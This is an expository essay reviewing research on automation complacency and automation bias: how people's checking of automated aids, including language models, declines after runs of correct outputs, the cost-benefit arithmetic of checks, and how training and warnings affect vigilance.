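Students in the group with an early failure went on opening nearly all the necessary readings even as their trust ratings recovered, although the positive loop should have reduced their checking. Two hours may have been too short for the decline to show. But the result also fits the finding, described earlier, that trust ratings are a poor guide to what people do. After the early failure, cross-checking may have become part of how these students did the job, whatever they thought of the aid.

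Habits can form in the other direction too. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of people working with automation. The simulation uses a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. It reproduced the basic complacency effect, the difference between constant and varying reliability, the effect of task complexity, and the benefit of handing control back to the operator from time to time.

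The simulation suggests that a fairly simple learning process may be enough to produce complacency, even if the user never makes a considered judgement that the aid deserves trust. Because the simulation was built to explain findings that psychologists already had, its success is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of a new finding would be. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which makes sense if people spend most of that practice watching the aid get things right.

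### Which checks people drop

The first experiment in the 2012 paper shows in more detail how checking changes. Fifty-six students worked with the same spacecraft simulation in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. In the other three, the aid gave either a diagnosis alone, a diagnosis with a list of recommended actions, or a diagnosis followed by automatic repair. The aid was right 18 times over three 40-minute blocks and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

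Manzey and colleagues distinguished the readings that students needed to confirm a diagnosis from others that were relevant but not essential. Over the three blocks, students opened fewer and fewer of the non-essential readings but kept opening about 93.5 per cent of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues see this as an improvement in efficiency, because students had learned which readings they needed and opened the others less often.

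For these students that is probably right. They had trained on a short list of possible faults, each with known symptoms. An officer who reads a summary of forty patrol reports has no such list, and the passage that exposes an error may be one she would have considered inessential. Skipping what seems inessential could therefore do her more harm than it did the students.

Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. They opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings when a diagnosis required only two, and 93.1 per cent when it required three or four. For the most complex faults, they also had to intervene in the system and watch how it responded, and they completed 91.1 per cent of the necessary steps. The decline was steepest among students whose aid carried out the repair itself. Most of them still opened the readings, but they tended to skip the interventions.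 If this applies to documents, people will give up laborious comparisons before quick ones, regardless of which are more likely to find a serious mistake.

### Checks that find nothing

When the aid finally gave its wrong diagnosis in that first experiment, 18 of the 42 students who had an aid accepted it. Of the 14 students working without one, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The kind of aid made no significant difference.

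Surprisingly, 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The logs recorded how long students spent on each reading. Those who caught the mistake spent much longer than in earlier blocks, presumably because something did not fit and they stopped to work out why, while those who accepted the diagnosis spent the same time as before. The two groups had spent about the same time per reading before the failure, so nobody could have used these times to predict who would miss it.

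In the second experiment, the researchers wanted to find out what such students had taken in, so they stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. The answers show three ways in which the 11 students in that experiment came to make a commission error.

Six had made an incomplete check. They accepted the diagnosis without opening all the readings they needed, which is complacency in its familiar form.

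Four had made an inattentive check. They had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. It would have been normal if the aid's diagnosis had been right. Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing. It resembles the simulated pilot's shortcut, which replaced an observed value with an expected one.

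Only one student had discounted the evidence. He had opened the readings and could report that they contradicted the aid, but he followed it anyway and could not clearly explain why.

A student who cannot recall a reading may still have noticed it, because accepting a diagnosis might lead the student to rebuild the memory to match. But only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall every reading they had checked, so the questions were not unreasonably hard. In the first experiment, successful students also spent longer on each reading. Together, the two experiments make a good case that inattentive checks happen, though four students are too few to show how common they are.

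The proportions are also a poor guide to other settings because the rate of commission errors depends heavily on details such as which fault the experimenters choose, even within one laboratory. In the first experiment, 5 of the 14 students with the most automated aid accepted the wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. In the second, 3 of the 22 students with the same aid and no early failure did so after 20 correct ones. Earlier studies with the same kind of task had produced rates between 21 and 75 per cent.

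Complacency can lower the catch rate as well as the checking rate, because checks can be inattentive. An officer may open every source, as her training requires, and still miss errors because she reads each passage expecting it to agree with the summary. Telling her to weigh the evidence more fairly would not help much, since nearly all the students who went wrong had not weighed it at all.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

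An aid can fail by giving bad advice or by giving none. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two in another process-control simulation. Two groups first completed several trials with a perfect aid. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and the other nothing. A third group worked without an aid throughout. Each aided group met only one kind of failure, and for the first time, so neither had more reason than the other to expect it. Wickens and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons had not controlled for such differences in expectation.

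When the aid gave no advice, people took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, probably because people who expect a diagnosis notice when it is missing and see that they have work to do, but a wrong diagnosis makes the work seem finished. Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids show when their confidence is low, which would prompt users to check the answer before accepting it.

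This seems to conflict with the finding that people monitoring several displays overlooked misses more often than false alarms, but those misses were silent. Language models can fail visibly or silently. If a model declines to answer, or the connection drops, the officer knows she must read the reports herself. If the model leaves an item out of a list, the list still looks complete, so she has no more reason to search than the people monitoring the displays had.

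### Errors made and errors noticed

Since only noticed failures push people back towards checking, it matters how many a user notices. Suppose a language model gets 2 per cent of its outputs wrong. A user checks 30 per cent of them, chosen at random, and her checks catch 60 per cent of the errors in the outputs she examines. The share of all outputs in which she notices an error is

error rate × checking rate × catch rate = 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.0036,

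or about one output in 278. The model is actually wrong once in every 50. In 1,000 outputs it makes twenty mistakes, and she sees three or four.

If she judges the model by the mistakes she remembers, she will think it more than five times as reliable as it is. That may persuade her to check only 10 per cent of its outputs. She will then notice one error per 833 outputs, and the model will seem three times as good as before although it has not changed. Checking less carefully has the same effect. If her catch rate fell from 60 to 30 per cent while she opened just as many sources, she would notice half as many errors and might think the model had improved.

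Long runs without a noticed error become normal. Over 100 outputs, the model makes two mistakes on average, but at a checking rate of 30 per cent the user has about a 70 per cent chance of noticing none. At 10 per cent, the chance is nearly 90 per cent. In the spacecraft experiment, trust took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover from a failure. Even at the 30 per cent rate, this user would see an average of more than 270 apparently correct outputs between noticed errors. No student had a run nearly that long, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the extra checking after a failure would last through one.

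She could get a better estimate by dividing the errors she finds by the number of outputs she checked instead of the number she received. If she checked 30 per cent of them, she would find between three and four errors in 300 checks, or about one in 83. This rate is still too low, because her checks miss four errors in ten, but it does not fall merely because she checks less. The method works only if she chooses the outputs at random. If she opens a source only when a summary looks odd, as the captain came to do, she learns little about the errors in summaries that look fine.

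The calculation assumes that only her own checks reveal errors. Some errors become apparent in other ways, as a wrong repair did when the spacecraft's alarm stayed red. A patrol may find no gun at a grid reference, and somebody may trace the mistake back to the summary. The negative loop can then work even for a user who checks very little. But the news may arrive weeks later or reach a different office, and people may blame the original report or assume that the enemy moved.

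A user who notices one error in 278 outputs might also be using a much better model, one that is wrong only 0.36 per cent of the time, and catching every mistake. Her experience would be the same with either model, even though about 16 errors in every 1,000 outputs would get past her with the original model and none would with the better one.

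## When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, raised a basic objection to complacency research in 2000. Someone who seldom looks at a reliable system may be looking as often as they should. To prove complacency, a researcher must work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. In 2003 Moray called people who look too seldom complacent, people who look too often sceptical, and people who look as often as they should "eutactic".

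### How to work out the right rate

In the 1960s John Senders used a theorem from signal processing to work out how often an observer needs to look at an instrument. To reconstruct a changing signal from separate readings, one must take readings at a rate at least twice the signal's highest frequency. If a pointer's movement contains frequencies up to W cycles per second, an observer needs 2W looks per second to keep track of it. A pointer with a W of 0.48 needs about one look a second, while a slower one with a W of 0.03 needs one about every 17 seconds.

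Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe Senders's test of this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days, and the rate at which they looked at a dial rose almost perfectly in line with W. The results fitted the theorem less well when he used six dials, some of them very slow. Going by the line he fitted to those results, people looked at the slowest dial about every five seconds, over three times as often as necessary, and at the fastest about every two seconds, half as often as necessary. In Moray's terms, the same people were sceptical about one dial and complacent about another. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and got similar results. Their eye-tracking data also showed that people chose when to look partly by where a pointer was and how fast it was moving, rather than looking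 at fixed intervals.

A later model by Carbonell accounts for the harm a missed signal can do, which the theorem leaves out. In the model, looking at one instrument postpones looking at the others, and the risk of ignoring an instrument is the harm done if it crosses a limit multiplied by the chance that it will. That chance grows with the time since the last look, and the best strategy is always to look at the instrument with the highest current risk.

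The 1993 experiment with the gauges had no such standard. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so someone who looked every thirty seconds would have caught a third of them, as people with constant automation did. We can't say whether thirty seconds was too long without knowing how bad a missed fault was compared with a drifting target, though the better results with varying automation suggest that looking more often would have had little downside.

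Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation of this kind. They scored each way of dividing attention among the tasks and calculated the most efficient one. It was the same however reliable the automation was, so in their model high reliability does not justify looking less. When they applied the model to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others, as the complacency account would predict. But these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain their poor performance. However, people could start out too lax and improve without ever reaching the right rate.

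### When a check pays

A gauge that was near the centre a second ago is probably still near it, but one correct grid reference is little guide to the next. For separate outputs like these the calculation is simpler. Let p be the chance that an output contains a consequential error, d the catch rate, L the loss that catching the error avoids, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user pays c for certain and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, through errors that the check misses. The check therefore pays when

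p × d × L > c.

Suppose a model gets 2 per cent of its outputs wrong, and a ten-minute check catches 60 per cent of those errors. If an error in a supply estimate would cause the staff 600 minutes of rework, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 600 = 7.2 minutes. That is less time than the check takes, so the officer should skip it. If an error would send a convoy down the wrong road and waste 6,000 minutes of people's time, the check saves an average of 72 minutes, so she should do it. The break-even point is an error that would waste about 833 minutes, or 14 hours.

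If a better model cut the error rate to 0.2 per cent, checking the convoy's route would save only 7.2 minutes on average and would no longer be worthwhile. Quicker checks, by contrast, would justify more checking. If a link to the right passage cut the check to one minute, the supply estimate would be worth checking too.

If the officer reads inattentively and her catch rate falls to three errors in ten, each check does half as much good, and some checks are no longer worth the time. She should then read more attentively, because those errors are still worth catching.

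Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both d and c in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers decided whether to approve actions that an AI agent proposed, such as sending a file. Half the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. With a plain prompt, people approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests, a catch rate of 45 per cent, and took a median of 16.3 seconds. A second interface repeated the restriction and stated what the action would do in combination with earlier steps. With it, people approved 24.2 per cent of the unsafe requests, a catch rate of about 76 per cent, and took a median of 33.2 seconds.

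If 2 per cent of requests were unsafe, the extra 17 seconds per decision would save time overall whenever an unsafe approval took more than about 46 minutes to put right. But people with the better interface also refused more of the legitimate requests, 14.2 per cent compared with 8.3 per cent. If each mistaken refusal took five minutes to sort out, the threshold would double to about 92 minutes. The simple rule leaves out these mistaken refusals, which matter most when errors are rare, because nearly every output is then correct and could be wrongly rejected. People may also catch a smaller share of unsafe requests when they meet one in every fifty decisions instead of one in every two.

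L is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. When an error would only cause hours of rework, it is easy to compare those hours with the minutes spent checking. But a wrong position for an enemy gun can get people killed, and somebody has to decide how much checking is justified to reduce that risk slightly. The captain is not a good person to decide this alone, because skipping the check saves her ten minutes while the harm from an error would fall on other people.

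### Checks on an agent's work

An early mistake by an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps, can ruin all the later work. If the agent gets each step right nine times in ten, it will complete a ten-step task without error only about 35 per cent of the time. A user who checks only at the end may have to search the whole history for the mistake and then wait while the agent redoes most of the work. But checking every step can take as much effort as doing the task without the agent.

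*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a decision model for placing checks between these extremes. For each possible next checkpoint, the model adds the time a check takes to the expected time for finding, correcting and redoing anything that has gone wrong since the last check. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest total time.

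In a trial, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 per cent, compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came in tasks where the error occurred early, which took about 29 per cent less time. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task slightly longer.

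This model measures only time, so an email to the wrong person counts for no more than the time it takes to redo the step. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions as a topic for later work. The model also assumes that every check catches any error present, although people in their preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In the main experiment, six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert, which someone whose agent has worked well for weeks may lack. Users can also cut routine checks and still supervise the agent. Experienced users may be doing this when they approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often.

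### What a run of correct outputs proves

All these calculations need a value for p, which people tend to estimate from how well the aid has done so far. A participant in Zhou and colleagues' study compared the agent to a new employee, who could show just the finished work after doing the task correctly several times. Several successes are weaker evidence of reliability than this comparison suggests.

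If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95 per cent upper bound the error rate at which so clean a run would happen only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 150 verified correct outputs, the bound is 2 per cent. An officer who has checked 150 summaries and found nothing wrong still can't rule out the error rate in the convoy example, where a check returned seven times what it cost.

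That check is no longer worth the time when the error rate falls below about 0.28 per cent. She would need about 1,080 clean checks, or 180 hours of checking, to bring the upper bound down that far. This standard is cautious, since the bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the evidence, not the most likely one. If she starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, her expected rate after n clean checks is 1/(n + 2), and she could stop after about 360. Even that would take her 60 hours, so it makes sense for staff to pool their results.

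Only verified outputs count towards n. If she received 1,000 summaries and checked 45 of them, her n is 45 and the bound is more than 6 per cent. Imperfect checks weaken the evidence further. If she catches six errors in ten, the bound after checking 150 outputs and finding no errors is about 3.3 per cent, because she may have missed some.

A run of correct outputs is also poor evidence about other tasks or later versions of the model. A model that summarizes road reports correctly may still miscopy grid references, and it may summarize road reports less well after its developer updates it.

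Errors may also cluster. Suppose the 150 outputs came from ten orders, and the model makes errors only when it misreads a whole order. The officer then has ten independent trials, not 150. Even if all ten orders are clean, the model might still be misreading as many as one order in four.

### Is complacency just a way to blame the operator?

Moray and Inagaki also had a moral objection. They wrote that calling behaviour complacent means "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes this passage in its article *Complacency*.

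Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study safety in complex work, took the criticism further. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that people mistake for a scientific explanation. They argued that explaining a problem as complacency only relabels it instead of breaking it into measurable parts, and that no result could refute the explanation. They also thought that people applied the idea to situations it was never meant to cover.

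Accident investigations give some grounds for this. Aerossurance reports that when British rail investigators reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005, they classified 75 per cent as involving "complacency and over familiarity", and it questions whether the term had become a convenient label. In one near miss, at Bessacarr near Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back from its work site safely with trains still running, and assumed it could do the same after lunch. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor, but that word explains less than the fact that they relied on a single safe walk.

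The article also describes safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones's proposal to ask instead whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. This distinction fits the cost-benefit rule well, because people who fail to perceive a risk have misjudged p or L, while those who accept it have decided that the check isn't worth the effort.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that the three critics had made factual and conceptual errors and had caricatured one of their frameworks for designing automated systems as "abracadabra". They also rejected the claim that ideas such as situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust are unfalsifiable folk concepts, arguing that these ideas help predict how people and systems perform together.

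The same defence works for complacency only if complacency leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. In the laboratory it does, and some predictions have turned out wrong, since complacency did not build up as expected in either the radar study or the spacecraft experiment. The charge that nothing could refute the idea is therefore wrong about experiments with planned failures and a comparison group, but right about an accident report in which the missed signal is the only evidence that anyone was complacent.

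The critics are also right that the word "complacency" invites blame, though much of the research does not. *Misconceptions of human factors concepts* (2019) gives the example of safety posters that tell employees to "overcome complacency", as if encouragement could correct it. A specialist would instead examine the design of the task. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to viewing people as components of a work system. The cost-benefit rule is open to that objection because it reduces a person to a catch rate and a cost. It can help a staff decide which checks to ask for, but it can't explain why someone's catch rate falls.

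Moray's demand for a standard is the criticism that has held up best, and Parasuraman and Manzey's later definition of complacency includes one. But a rough standard is often enough. Suppose the captain's model makes a consequential error in only one grid reference in 1,000, and her ten-minute check would catch only three in ten of those errors. The check is still worthwhile if an error would be worse than losing about 560 hours of work, and a soldier's death caused by a misplaced enemy gun is far worse than that. So even without knowing exactly how much checking is optimal, we can conclude that she should have opened the original report.

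## Why experience on the job outweighs instruction

The captain's instructors had told her that the model makes mistakes and taught her to open the original report, which she did for weeks. In hundreds of cases, she looked for a mistake and found none. Psychologists who study risky choice distinguish learning from description, as she did from her instructors, from learning from experience, as she did by using the model. They have found that people may treat the same rare event quite differently depending on how they learned of it.

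*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look it up read that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor has the same figures but has also vaccinated many children, probably without seeing either reaction. The parents and doctor may therefore disagree about the vaccine.

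### Choosing from a description and choosing from samples

To test this, Hertwig and colleagues had 100 students in Haifa choose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read what each gamble paid and how likely each outcome was. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, one for each gamble. Each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that gamble, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money. In each group, 25 students worked on each of the six problems.

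In the problem closest to the captain's, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent gambled, compared with 72 per cent of those who sampled. Those who sampled were also less drawn to a rare prize. When the choice was between a certain gain of 3 points and a one-in-ten chance of winning 32, 20 per cent of them gambled, compared with 48 per cent of those who read the odds. Over the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Every difference was in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, though one was not statistically significant.

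Much of this happened because the students sampled so little. They clicked a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. In the problem with the 32-point prize, 18 of the 25 samplers never saw the prize. Across all problems, 78 per cent of samplers saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied.

Recent outcomes also counted for more than early ones. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's samples in half and used the average payoffs in each half to predict the final choice. The later half predicted 75 per cent of choices correctly and the earlier half 59 per cent. This reliance on recent outcomes can lead people to give rare events too little weight even after a long series, because the last few outcomes are unlikely to include one. If the same holds for people using a language model, an officer who caught a serious mistake in March may give it little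 weight by June.

### Fifty outputs without an error

The effect of small samples is easy to work out for an aid that is nearly always right. Suppose a model makes an error in 1 per cent of its outputs, independently of one another, and a user checks every output perfectly. The chance that she sees no error in her first 50 is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

Of 1,000 such users, about 605 would see no error, 306 would see one and 89 would see two or more. The average of half an error each matches the model's true error rate, but to the 605 the model would appear never to fail, and to the 306 it would appear to fail twice as often as it does. Even after 100 outputs, 37 per cent of the users would still have seen no error.

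In practice, users check less thoroughly. If a user checks 30 per cent of outputs and catches 60 per cent of the errors in them, as in the earlier example, the chance of noticing nothing wrong in 50 outputs rises to 91 per cent.

Such a run is weak evidence, as the earlier calculation of upper bounds showed. Suppose she began by thinking error rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely. After 50 checks that would have caught any error and found none, she should still give the worse rate a 39 per cent chance. An instructor who had measured the error rate on several thousand outputs would know it far better than she does, but she heard the instructor's figure only once, and she sees the model produce correct outputs every day.

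Colleagues don't automatically correct for this. If ten officers each check 50 outputs, there is a better than 99 per cent chance that at least one of them will find an error. But most will find none, and unless the others describe what they found, those officers will go on judging the model by their own checks alone.

### How much of the gap is sampling luck

In 2006, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar challenged the interpretation of the button experiment. They argued that people who never saw the rare event did not know it existed, so they were not giving it too little weight. Statistics alone might then explain the gap, without a new psychology of choice.

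The results from the problem with the 32-point loss give this argument a good deal of support. All 12 students who saw the loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least that often, six (46 per cent) took it, which is fairly close to the 36 per cent among students who had read the odds. The remaining difference could easily be chance with so few people, although one might have expected the 13 to be more cautious than the readers, because some of them had seen the loss more often than its probability implied.

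Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, accept that sampling error matters but argue that people underweight rare events more than it can explain. The cause affects which remedy is likely to work. If sampling error is the only cause, a staff could correct for it by showing every officer a pooled record of the errors the group has found. If people also discount rare events they have seen, the pooled record would help less, and recent examples might help more than a yearly total.

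On either account, the typical user of a reliable aid will behave as if its errors were rarer than they are. But the button experiment differs from the captain's situation in two ways. Its rare events had probabilities between 2.5 and 20 per cent, so most were much more common than a good model's errors. More importantly, the students who sampled had no description, whereas the captain had both a warning and months of experience.

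### A warning before or after safe experience

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, studied people who had both experience and instruction. Participants clicked one of two buttons 100 times. The safe button always paid 10 cents. The risky one paid 13 cents, except for a one-in-1,000 chance on each click of losing $15. Choosing the safe button is a little like checking an aid's output, since it means giving up a small, certain benefit each time to avoid a rare and much larger loss.

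Some participants read a warning about the $15 loss before their first click. The others read it after 50 clicks and also learned that the risk had been there from the start. Everyone had the same information for the last 50 clicks, so a perfectly logical person would behave the same way in either group during that stretch.

In the first experiment, people warned late chose the risky button more often than people warned early, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. It might also have arisen because people warned early had tried the risky button less and so had seen less of its benefit. In the second experiment, the screen therefore showed after each click what both buttons would have paid. Over the last 50 clicks, people warned late chose the risky button 80 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for people warned early.

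Barron and colleagues had excluded from this analysis anyone who saw the $15 loss, which could have removed more of the bold participants from one group than from the other. A third experiment avoided this problem by charging any losses at the end, and its figures were 71 and 46 per cent.

These results count partly against the idea that experience outweighs instruction. People who were warned early had the same run of safe outcomes but were still more cautious. Barron and colleagues estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of the difference came from a lasting change in willingness to take the risk. The rest came from people's tendency to repeat what they had been doing, and this part faded quickly once everybody had been warned.

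A late warning had much less effect than an early one. If this carries over to offices, a reminder sent to staff who have used a model for months without trouble will have less effect than one given on their first day. Barron and colleagues describe a similar pattern with cisapride, a stomach drug. After American regulators ordered a prominent warning on its label in 1995, use fell by 17 per cent among new patients and rose by 2 per cent among those who had taken it before. Patients who knew the drug suited them may have had good reason to continue, so the comparison is only suggestive.

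Research on product warnings has repeatedly found a similar pattern, called the familiarity effect. According to Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, people who are more familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, remember or obey a warning about it. He adds that how familiar people feel with a product is only loosely related to how much they have used it. An officer might therefore feel that she knows a model well long before she has seen enough of its output to judge it.

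### When an early warning loses its force

Even people who were warned early took the risk about half the time. In another experiment, participants read a full description of both buttons, decided in advance how to use 100 plays, and chose the risky button for only about a quarter of them. People in the earlier experiments had also read about the loss, but they had learned about the extra three cents by earning it. The experiments used different procedures, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the comparison suggests that repeatedly collecting a small reward makes people more willing to run a risk they have read about.

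The fourth experiment is the most useful for course designers. Participants again received the warning either at the start or after 50 rounds, but they spent those first 50 rounds only watching what the buttons paid. When they then began choosing for money, the groups did not differ significantly, and those warned early took the risk 77 per cent of the time. Barron and colleagues concluded that an early warning works when it comes as people start making decisions, and that giving it before they see any payoffs is not enough.

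A lecture on a model's errors, followed by an hour of demonstrations in which the model performs well, looks a lot like that fourth experiment. Trainees would probably keep more of the warning if they had to decide during the course which outputs to accept and what to check. All these experiments took 10 to 30 minutes, so they can't show whether an early warning would still make people cautious after three months of good summaries.

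### Practice does not help much by itself

Teaching people to use an automated system well does not necessarily teach them to catch its failures. Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman (2001) found that up to an hour of practice did not protect people against complacency. In *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, Singh, Singh and Saha (2007) gave 80 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation, using a version of the flight simulation from the 1993 experiment. In the hour-long test that followed, the group with 30 minutes of training detected 49 per cent of the automation's failures, and the group with 60 minutes detected 51 per cent.

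People given the longer training responded faster to the failures they detected and managed the fuel better, but they were no more likely to notice when the automation failed. As in 1993, detection depended much more on whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. People detected 41 per cent of failures when it was constant and 59 per cent when it varied. With constant reliability, detection also got worse over the hour, whereas in the 1993 experiment it had started low and stayed low.

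Another kind of practice, variable-priority training, targets attention. Trainees practise several tasks together while the instructor keeps changing which one matters most, so they learn to shift their attention deliberately instead of leaving it on the most pressing task. If people miss failures because other work absorbs them, this should help more than ordinary practice. But it teaches people to follow priorities set by someone else. An officer could become very good at dividing her attention and still give none of it to checking, because her commander has made clear that the briefing comes first.

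### Trainees who met failures and trainees who were told of them

An instructor can also make the aid fail during training, so that trainees experience failures instead of only hearing about them. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper tried this in 2006 with the simulated spacecraft. Some trainees saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others only learned that it might fail. Those who had seen the failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when the aid reported no fault.

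The experiment by Bahner and colleagues mentioned earlier instead exposed trainees to missed alarms. All 24 participants learned to run the spacecraft by hand on one day and to use the aid on the next. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training. Participants wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter went through the results with them after each 20-minute unit, so they learned of any failure they had missed.

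In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Among participants who had only heard that this could happen, 80 per cent failed to notice the fault before the spacecraft reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed alarms. The experienced group had also looked at more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute versus 14.

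This comparison, like the button experiment, contrasts people who have been told about a rare event with people who have seen it. It doesn't fully isolate that difference, because the experienced group had also practised finding a fault without an alarm and received feedback on how well they did. They may therefore have been more skilled as well as more suspicious.

The advantage disappeared at the next missed alarm. By then the group that had only been warned had also seen the aid fail, and 22 per cent of them overlooked the missed alarm, compared with 18 per cent of the experienced group. One failure during use had roughly the same effect on them as the training had on the experienced group. An early wrong diagnosis had a similar effect on the students in the study by Reichenbach and colleagues. Users of a language model can't count on learning this way, because many of the model's errors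 are never discovered.

For the last fault in the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, a kind of failure neither group had encountered. Seventy-four per cent of participants accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Before that, both groups had opened only about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Learning that the aid's alarm could fail had not made participants more suspicious of its diagnoses.

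Bahner and colleagues consider this in some ways desirable, because it shows that people can distinguish the parts of an aid that fail from the parts that don't. It also means that a training course has to include every important kind of failure. That is feasible for an aid with two functions and a short list of faults. It is harder for a language model, which can get a number wrong, leave out a paragraph, invent a source or misread who supports whom. Trainees who have caught it inventing a source may learn only to look up sources. Its developer may also release a new version that fails in a way nobody had seen when the instructors wrote the course.

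The experiments are good evidence that experiencing a failure works better than being told about one, but they do not show how long the benefit lasts. The tests took place on the same day as the training with the aid, and the protection had to last through only nine correct alarms.

### Physicians with twenty hours of AI training

Qazi and colleagues tested people with much more instruction in their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who used a language model after completing a 20-hour course on what such models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

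Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference works, and could ignore the recommendations. Half of the physicians received the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

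Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the arguments for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 per cent with the real recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the altered ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with the real recommendations and 76.1 per cent with the altered ones. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If all the harm occurred in the other three, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points, twice the average difference.

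The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it matters little that better models have since replaced ChatGPT-4o. Half the recommendations were wrong, which matters more. A physician who caught the first error had good reason to distrust the rest, so people might have been more alert in this trial than with a model that errs once in a hundred cases. But they also knew that the cases were fictitious and that no patient would suffer from a mistake, which may have made them less alert.

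Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result may be just the ordinary effect of wrong information. This objection is serious because a colleague's mistaken note or a faulty laboratory result would presumably lower physicians' scores too, and nobody would call that automation bias. A trial could test whether the source mattered by giving all physicians the same wrong recommendation, telling some that it came from a model and others that it came from a colleague. It could also record what they looked up before answering, because a physician who consulted two reference works and was still misled was not complacent.

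The trial had no group without recommendations, so it can't show how much of the difference in scores came from good advice helping the physicians and how much from bad advice misleading them. If they would have scored 74 per cent on their own, good advice raised their scores by about 11 points and bad advice left them roughly unchanged. If they would have scored 84 per cent, bad advice accounts for nearly all the difference.

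The trial also lacked an untrained group, which is a bigger limitation for the question of instruction. Physicians without the course might have lost 25 points, in which case the training prevented almost half of the damage, or they might have lost the same 14. The trial is decent evidence that 20 hours of instruction did not make physicians immune to planted errors, but it does not measure what the instruction added. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of prompts shown during use, can't measure this either, because all 72 physicians it enrolled were AI-trained.

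### Erasing a lesson over months

There is little direct evidence that a few months of correct answers from an AI aid erase what people learned in class. The experiments in this section tested people for minutes or hours, and none followed trained users through months of work. Research on teaching people to question language models is also at an early stage. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which piloted a lecture and a chatbot exercise for second-year medical students, describes the evidence on automation bias at that stage of training as limited.

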